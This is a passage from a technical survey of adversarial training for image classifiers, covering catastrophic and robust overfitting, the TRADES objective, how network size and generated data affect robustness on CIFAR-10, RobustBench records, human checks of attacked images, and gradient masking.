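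#### How to detect it

The collapse doesn't show up in the training log, so the trainer has to run a multi-step attack strong enough to detect it on held-out images after every epoch. When Pan tested a collapsing network with three PGD steps of 2/255, its measured robust accuracy rose to 86%, but ten steps broke the network. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget of 8/255.

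Frequent checks can reveal earlier signs of collapse. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the two attack directions declined over the 200 to 300 mini-batches before the collapse. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found a similar signal in the Euclidean length of a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack, which drops when the gradient's signs change between steps. The length revealed the collapse even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of images.

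Ten-step PGD still misses some collapses. Pan reports one run in which accuracy against ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) tested ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be linear around each image. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 50.7% against ten-step PGD but 32.5% against AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.3 points. Two sound runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce that mean and deviation.

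#### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion addressed the cause directly in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). They found that a random start makes the linear approximation behind FGSM more accurate but doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

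Here η is a random point in the ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradient has the same direction at both points, and in that case one step is nearly as good as many. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which makes each update much slower.

Remedies that need less computation change the attack. N-FGSM (2022) starts from stronger noise and leaves out the clipping. FGSM-PGI (2022) starts from perturbations saved in earlier epochs, which takes extra memory. LIET (2025) removes label information from the attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts vary the number of steps. At the start of each epoch, they measure the length of the attack's perturbation, then add two steps if it is too short or halve the number of steps if it is long enough.

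Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods under the same conditions. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer network at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 |
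| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 |

Plain FGSM may have collapsed despite its 37.3%, because Pan and Yao kept the weights with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images, which can come from before a collapse. The large spread for FGSM with a random start shows how much its result depends on chance. GradAlign is stable but saves little time, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it took longer than PGD training (10.0 hours against 7.9).

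The fair comparison for LIET is with PGD training in the last row, because the single-step methods in the benchmark also use weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network. In that comparison, LIET comes within half a point of PGD while taking about 40% as long. Its apparent lead of almost six points is over PGD training without weight averaging. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

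N-FGSM did worse with the abnormal-example penalty that Lin developed from his analysis than without it. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 47.4%, slightly below N-FGSM alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, it averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7, while N-FGSM alone reached 18.8%.

Pan's own remedy reverses a collapse after it begins. After each epoch, it resets the weights to their running average if PGD accuracy on the validation images is more than 8 points below its best value so far. Combined with two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack in about an hour. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed.

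Lag in the average explains much of the effect more simply than Pan's argument that the harmful drift averages out over time. Each update gives the new weights only 0.05% of the average, so after 100 mini-batches the weights from that period make up about 5% of it, and the average stays robust at first. Lag can't explain why the average never collapsed in 7 of the 11 benchmark runs where training collapsed, but it fits the narrow margin for timing the reset. On one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset an epoch later and led to 7.9%.

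The method also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average collapses too. Pan notes that four successful CIFAR-10 runs are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%, so they are little evidence of reliability.

### Robust overfitting

Even with a strong training attack, training can fail in a slower way, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). During PGD training, robust accuracy on test images peaks, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines while the robust loss on the training images continues to fall. In the earlier comparison by Robey's group, the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy declined by more than six points after its peak.

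*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts the gradual decline in robust overfitting with the sudden fall to near zero in catastrophic overfitting. A trainer can also tell them apart by running PGD on the training images. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD makes the network misclassify even those images. In robust overfitting, the network resists PGD on them, but this resistance doesn't carry over to new images.

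The first remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets aside some training images, measures robust accuracy on them after every epoch and keeps the weights with the best score. Using the test set to choose the weights would exaggerate the reported accuracy, because that figure would be the best of a hundred noisy scores. With 1,000 validation images, as in the benchmark above, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. This is precise enough to detect a six-point decline but not to choose reliably between neighbouring epochs.

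Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone recovered most of the gains that newer training methods had claimed over PGD training. Their network, trained with PGD and stopped early, has 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 44.04% for the entry listed under the MIT method. Their network is also twice as wide, so early stopping doesn't account for the whole difference.

Weight averaging helps further. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the robust accuracy of PGD training with early stopping from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It added almost nothing to the running time but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three points.

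The cause is less clear than the remedies. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives two possible causes from earlier experiments: a sharply curved loss and the memorisation of training images that the network cannot learn to classify robustly in a way that generalises. Labels that give all the probability to one class may also contribute, according to work cited in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026). That work replaces them with softer labels derived from the network's own predictions. More training data also raises robust accuracy, as would be expected if memorisation is a cause.

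Training settings affect results enough to obscure these comparisons. With early stopping and the same 18-layer design on CIFAR-10, PGD training scored 44.3% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark and 48.3% in You and Lee's experiments. Their learning-rate schedules differed, among other things. A one-point improvement over a PGD result taken from another paper is therefore weak evidence of a better method.

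### The loss of clean accuracy

Even a successful run usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On MNIST the drop was small, from 99.2% to 98.8% for the MIT group's network. On CIFAR-10 the wide network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They used an artificial classification problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

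With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, a single weak feature indicates the label correctly only 54% of the time, but the sign of their average does so 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.2 cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

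No classifier can achieve both the best possible clean accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features follow the distribution for the label −1. Without an attacker, such inputs come from the 5% of negative examples whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, they also come from the 95% of positive examples whose strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must misclassify one of them. The second case is 19 times as common, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data would not remove this limit, because it follows from the distribution itself.

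The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that real images are like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020), measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found that they were greater than 2ε. The balls around these images therefore don't overlap, so some function labels all of them correctly and robustly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because samples from the artificial problem would pass the same test. Two random points with 900 features almost always differ by far more than 0.4 in at least one feature.

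A stronger reply is that much of the loss of clean accuracy comes from limited data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that training on altered examples can reduce clean accuracy even when the best possible classifier is both accurate and robust. With too few examples, the extra constraints can lead training to a worse solution. They also found that adding unlabelled data reduced this loss.

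Current results support this explanation for CIFAR-10. The leading entry on RobustBench, a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The leaderboard's ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points more. Most of the 7.9 points lost in 2017 were therefore not inherent in the task. The ordinary network is smaller and had no synthetic images, so a fairer comparison could show a larger gap, and some loss may be unavoidable.

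### TRADES

Whatever its cause, a trainer with a given network and dataset has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. PGD training has no direct control for this, apart from the choice of ε. Zhang, Yu and colleagues provided one in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Their method, TRADES, starts from the earlier division of robust error into clean error and the share of correctly classified inputs close to the boundary. It gives each part its own term:

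$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a second list q departs from the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second, weighted by β, penalises any change in the output that the attacker can cause, whether or not the original answer was correct. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large β favours a network that gives the same output for every image.

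Suppose two networks each give these probabilities to the correct one of two classes:

| Network | Probability, clean image | Probability, attacked image | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The TRADES loss is lower for A when β = 1, because A is more confident on the clean image, and lower for B when β = 6, because B's output hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%.

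The inner problem changes as well, because the attacker now maximises the divergence and doesn't use the label. The divergence has its minimum value, zero, at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. An attack that started there would never move, so TRADES begins with a small random displacement.

On RobustBench, TRADES has 53.08% robust accuracy, nine points higher than the entry for the MIT method with the same architecture, but its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower. Much of the lead in robust accuracy may come from differences in how long the networks trained and when training stopped. When You and Lee used early stopping for both methods, TRADES reached 50.16% robust accuracy and PGD training reached 48.33%. TRADES also had slightly higher clean accuracy, 82.11% against 81.53%, but took 3.5 hours instead of 2.3.

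A related objective from You and Lee keeps the ordinary PGD attack. It sums the clean loss, the first-order increase in loss caused by the attack, and a quarter of the squared change in the logits. This sum is never smaller than the loss at the attacked image. With ten-step PGD, the new objective raised robust accuracy to 49.91% and lowered clean accuracy to 80.24%. It bounds the loss only at the input the attack found, so training can still go wrong if the attack is weak. Combining the objective with FGSM from a random start lowered robust accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48%.

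## Choosing the network size and the amount of data

Mądry and colleagues emphasize the choice of network over the choice of data. They argue that, for a given perturbation set, the lowest robust loss a trainer can reach depends entirely on the architecture, so good attacks and good weight updates don't help if the network can't represent a robust classifier. This is true of the average loss over all possible images, but a trainer has only a finite number of them, and later work found that their number and quality matter at least as much as the network's size.

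### Separating balls instead of points

Robustness can require a more complicated boundary. For example, suppose two inputs of class A lie at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and one input of class B lies at (1, −0.2). The horizontal line at height −0.1 separates the classes.

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.3, the squares of allowed inputs around the three points don't overlap, because B is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 from both A points. But no straight line separates B's square from the two A squares. If the attacker lowers both A points by 0.1 and raises B by 0.1, B lies halfway between the A points, so any line with both A points on one side has B on that side too. A robust classifier does exist. For example, it can answer B whenever the first coordinate is between 0.5 and 1.5, which requires two thresholds instead of the one that the ordinary classifier needed.

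The MIT paper makes this argument with a drawing of more points and their squares. It shows that a robust boundary can be more complicated, but how often it has to be depends on the data. If B were at (1, −2), a straight line would still work. The evidence that robust networks need more capacity therefore comes from experiments.

### What happened when the MIT group enlarged its networks

For MNIST, the group started with a very small convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained a network of each size on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images with ε = 0.3.

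Under PGD training, the smallest networks learned to predict the same class for every image, although the same networks became accurate classifiers when trained on clean images. For a weak network, this is a sensible solution to the min-max problem. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every image has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. If the network can't tell digits apart without letting an attacker push its average loss above 2.30, then giving the same probabilities for every image minimizes its robust loss. The robust loss fell as the networks grew.

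For CIFAR-10, the group compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider, which multiplies the number of weights in most layers by about a hundred:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Narrow, PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
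| Wide, PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Size alone gives almost no protection. Without PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy under PGD only from 0.8% to 3.5%.

With PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy and only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. The wider network mainly helped by reducing the clean accuracy lost to PGD training, from 13.3 points to 7.9. The paper's introduction claims that networks need a "significantly larger capacity" to withstand strong attacks reliably. These results support a weaker claim, because on CIFAR-10 neither network withstood them reliably, and the narrow one was nearly as robust as the wide one.

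Comparing only two networks gives weak evidence about the effect of size, and this comparison may understate the benefit of a larger network. Both networks trained on the same 50,000 images. A larger network can memorise more of them, so robust overfitting may have reduced the gain.

### What theory says about size

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* (2019) proves that the MIT group's explanation is possible. It constructs artificial tasks in which a simple classifier is accurate, even under random noise, but only a more complex one is accurate under ℓ∞ attack.

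In one such task, an image has 1,000 pixels, each either +1 or −1, and each pixel equals the label y with a probability of 55%. The sign of the pixels' sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time. The sum averages only 100 in the direction of the right label, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.2 can shift it by 200 and reduce accuracy to about 0.1%. A linear classifier can resist the attack by using just three pixels, but then it is right only 57% of the time. A classifier that rounds every pixel to +1 or −1 before adding them up stays 99.9% accurate because the attack can't change any pixel's sign, but the rounding takes an extra non-linear layer.

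In the artificial problem of Tsipras and his co-authors, no classifier of any size could have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Here that trade-off applies only to the simple classifiers, so a larger network avoids it.

Mądry and colleagues at MIT found that their MNIST network had learned something very close to rounding. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters only rescale the image, and the ReLU function after them sets every pixel below some threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. These features weren't sufficient on their own. When the group tried to build them into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made that network misclassify every test image.

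Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) asks how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the Euclidean length of the change in the input that causes it. Suppose that there are n training examples in d dimensions, that the labels contain some noise, and that a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise level. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

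$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

When p is close to n, which is roughly enough parameters to fit the labels, the constant is at least of order √d. Making it independent of the dimension takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many.

The proof is a counting argument. The isoperimetry in the title implies that, in high dimension d, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at most inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant C therefore matches the noise in n labels with a probability of only about e^(−nd/C²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/C² for one of them to match the noise.

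MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million, while the MIT network has about 3 million weights. The network's success doesn't contradict the theorem, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels and the relevant d is therefore smaller, as Bubeck and Sellke note. The theorem also concerns smoothness everywhere in the Euclidean norm, and applies only to models that partly memorise noise. It gives a necessary size, but a network of that size may still not be robust.

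*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for two well-separated classes, a ReLU network with on the order of nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify all n training images of dimension d. But for some data distributions, robustness on new images requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d, even when a linear classifier separates the clean data. If the images lie on a surface of lower dimension k, the growth is exponential in k instead. These exponential bounds are for worst-case distributions, and nobody knows how close natural images come to them. Still, the result shows that a large network's robustness on its training set is poor evidence of its robustness on new images.

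More parameters can also do harm. In *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training* (2024), Hassani and Javanmard studied adversarially trained random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random initial values while training adjusts the second layer. They derived an exact formula for the robust error on new data when the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of hidden units grow in proportion, and found that a very large number of units can increase this error. Extra units in a random-feature model can't learn useful features, so the comparison with a deep network is loose. Other theorists look for conditions under which fitting the training set perfectly is harmless. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies this question for a two-layer transformer, and its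 synthetic experiments use at most 22 training samples.

None of these results gives a usable formula for choosing the network size. In all of them the right size depends on the data, and in several it depends directly on the number of examples.

### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar, Mądry and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) how much more data robust generalization can require than standard generalization. In their main model, the points in each of the two classes are normally distributed around a centre, and the two centres are opposite each other.

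In a simple example with two classes, each image has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel of one class's centre is +1 or −1, and the other class's centre has all the signs reversed. An image is its class's centre plus noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each pixel. One labelled image, multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 pixels, so accuracy on clean images is above 99.9%.

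The noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack, because the attacker reduces the margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, as in the earlier linear example, and this norm adds up absolute values. The weights have an average absolute value of about 4.1, so at ε = 0.5 the attacker subtracts about 2 per pixel from a margin that averages 1 per pixel, and robust accuracy is practically zero. If the learner averages ten labelled images, the noise shrinks and the average absolute value falls to 1.5. The attacker then subtracts only 0.75 per pixel, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

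If the noise grows as d^¼, where d is the dimension, one example can be enough for clean accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows like ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better in this model, so the cause is too little data rather than a poor training method. In a second model, whose pixels are +1 or −1 as in the rounding example, the gap exists for linear classifiers but disappears once the classifier rounds its inputs. This may partly explain why MNIST proved so much easier than CIFAR-10.

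Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the additional images don't need labels. In the example above, the classifier built from one labelled image can label new ones with more than 99.9% accuracy, and averaging the new images with these predicted labels gives nearly the same weights as using the true labels. For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a larger collection, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and trained a robust network on these and the original CIFAR-10 images. The network has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

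Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the real pictures with images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images step by step, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Their best network trained with 100 million generated images and reached 66.10%. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and reached 70.69% with the same architecture and half as many generated images.

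It is surprising that generated images help, since a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has no information that the original 50,000 images lack. The robust classifier apparently fails to extract that information on its own. Generated images plausibly help because they are realistic variations on the originals, and a network that rarely trains on the same picture twice has little opportunity to memorise.

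### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

RobustBench provides a consistent history of the best results. These are the main steps at ε = 8/255 in a copy from April 2026. WRN-34-10, for example, is a wide residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width.

| Method | Year | Network | Additional images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 2018 | WRN-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
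| TRADES | 2019 | WRN-34-10 | none | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 real | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | WRN-70-16 | real | 65.87% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The 2020 entry is from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and the last is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Progress has slowed, with almost 22 points gained by the end of 2020 and fewer than 8 since. One later entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, but a further attack lowers its score to 73.10%, so it ranks second.

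The networks, the data and the training methods all changed over time. Comparing entries that differ in only one of these gives a rough idea of what each contributed.

Changes in training, including better losses, early stopping and weight averaging, make a large difference. Among the entries for WRN-34-10 without additional images, the best has 58.04%, 14 points above the entry for the MIT method.

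In the cleanest comparison, from a 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues, additional real images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-70-16 by nearly 9 points, from 57.14% to 65.87%. Wang's gain with fewer images suggests that the quality of the data matters as well as the quantity, though his group's training settings may explain some of the gain.

The effect of size depends on the data. Without additional images, two papers on the leaderboard report gains of 5 and 7 points when they replace an 18-layer network of about 11 million weights with WRN-34-10, which has 48 million. Beyond that size the gains nearly vanish. Five papers trained WRN-34-10 or WRN-34-20 and then something larger on CIFAR-10 alone, and gained between 0.3 and 1.4 points. With additional images, a large network is still worth having:

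| Additional images | 18 layers (11 million weights) | WRN-28-10 (36 million) | WRN-70-16 (267 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |

The middle row is from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. The 18-layer network trained with 100 million generated images is more robust than any WRN-34-10 trained without additional images, although it has less than a quarter of the weights. So the 2017 advice to enlarge the network was incomplete. Someone who has only the original 50,000 images gains little from using a network larger than medium-sized.

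Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the activation function, weight averaging and the use of a million generated images. They then fitted a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from these choices, and found that generated data, the loss function and the number of parameters were the most informative. The choice of loss and weight averaging made a large difference when the networks were trained without generated data. Adding generated data made these choices matter less and size matter more.

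### Large vision transformers

Until recently, nearly all the leading CIFAR-10 entries were wide residual networks. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, did worse on small datasets. RobustBench lists a 2022 transformer at 57.58%.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, attribute this to a lack of data. They trained transformers with TRADES on a mixture of real images and 50 million generated ones, and report 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack for their largest model, ViT-L/2, which is 1.3 points above the RobustBench leader. The April 2026 copy of RobustBench doesn't list the model, so the figure is self-reported.

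Their ablations separate some of the causes:

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With 2,000 epochs of training, enlarging the network added 0.9 points. Training the smaller network three times as long added 1.2 points. The larger network gained another 2.8 points when trained five times as long.

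Generated data had a much larger effect. After 1,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 had 56.9% accuracy against 40-step PGD when it trained only on the original images, and 73.8% when nine tenths of its images were generated. Part of this difference is probably due to robust overfitting, because Wu and colleagues didn't use early stopping, and 1,000 epochs on 50,000 images is long enough to overfit. Training on generated images alone gave 73.6%, almost as much as the best mixture.

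The optimiser mattered too. Switching from SGD to Lion, whose updates use only signs, as PGD's steps do, raised ViT-B/2's clean accuracy from 75.06% to 94.35%. The same switch raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by just 0.1 points. An earlier group that tried transformers with SGD could easily have blamed the architecture for the low accuracy.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted one for computation alone, and found that the best robust accuracy in their runs grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which raises 50% to 51.2%. They varied computation by a factor of about a hundred but never used more than a million generated images, so this exponent describes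 the effect of adding computation while the dataset stays nearly fixed.

Bartoldson and colleagues let the dataset grow as well. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators, whose quality they measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they are identical. Their generators ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. In total, the study took more than 230 training runs. For a network with N weights and D training images, their main formula is

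$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

where B and E depend on the FID. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images.

Because the exponents are small, N has to grow by a factor of 18 to halve the first term, and D has to grow by a factor of 20 to halve the second. Computation is proportional to N times D, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much computation.

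The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. With good generators, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, as in a well-known scaling law for language models. With poor ones, more of the computation should go to a larger network, because extra images add less. By this standard, the previous record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%, almost a point higher. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%. Their record of 73.71% took 366 million weights, 500 million training samples drawn from 300 million different generated images, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

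For perfect generated data, with an FID of zero, E is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their runs. This loss converts to about 90%, where they expect robust accuracy to level off. For data of the quality their best generator produces, E is about 0.56, which converts to only 84%. A second formula they fitted gives an E of 0.52 for perfect data, or about 87%. The best network reaches 74%, so all these limits are extrapolations well beyond the data, and the choice of formula alone changes the limit for perfect data by about three points.

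They estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their record, so the approach would be impractical even if the estimate were far off. However, the estimate assumes the training method and architecture of 2024, and past changes in both have added several points.

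### Do people do better?

A limit of 90% could mean that the networks have a defect, or that about 10% of the attacked images no longer show what their labels claim. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and then the originals, and marked each answer as confident or not. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

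The three people correctly classified an average of about 64% of the attacked images. If they also classified correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if one of the four participants recognised it with confidence or at least two got it right. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, looked like something else after the attack. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the participants' accuracy is 96.46%.

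The close agreement between the predicted limit and the human result may be partly a coincidence. People correctly identified about 25% fewer attacked images than originals, which means they misclassified between 11% and 15% of the originals. Roughly a third of their errors would therefore have occurred without any attack. The sample is also tiny, and the participants belonged to the team whose hypothesis they were testing. The 90% depends, too, on which network is attacked. This attack targeted only one, and earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily. Attacking a better network might produce more invalid images, which would lower the human score.

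The finding that some of the images are invalid is more reliable, since anyone can check it by looking at them. The min-max formula assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label, and ε = 8/255 allows changes that do. On those images, the benchmark penalises a network for giving the answer most people would give.

This explains only part of the remaining error, because 1,902 of the network's 2,629 mistakes were on images that people could still recognise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient upward until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible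 dimensions, while real images of a class vary in only 10 to 20. A set with that many dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set.

Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where this dimension was lower, but even for the most robust networks the dimension was far higher than for real images. The correlation doesn't establish that the dimension causes the errors. The threshold of 0.9 used by Salvatore and colleagues also complicates the comparison. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on real test images, so the sampled inputs received higher probabilities than most photographs do.

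## Measuring robustness with attacks stronger than the training attack

The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, which means that AutoAttack found no error on 73.71% of the test images. This figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find errors on some of those images too, and the errors already found would still count. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack works, since a single successful attack is enough to break a defence.

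Testers combine attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each leave a network with 60% accuracy. If they succeed on different images, the network's true robust accuracy is at most 20%, but averaging the two results would give 60%.

### Gradient masking

An upper bound can be far too high when the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. In the earlier examples, the linear classifier has weights (2, −1) and the input is (0.6, 0.2). With ε = 0.4, an attacker can reach (0.2, 0.6), where the margin is −0.2 and the classifier predicts the wrong label. Two changes to the classifier stop PGD from finding this point, even though the point is still misclassified.

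One is to round each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying. The output is then a step function of the pixels, with a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jumps, so PGD stays wherever it starts. The point (0.2, 0.6) is still misclassified. Rounding did protect the classifier in the earlier example with pixels of +1 and −1, but here the steps are only 0.1 wide and the attacker can move each pixel by 0.4.

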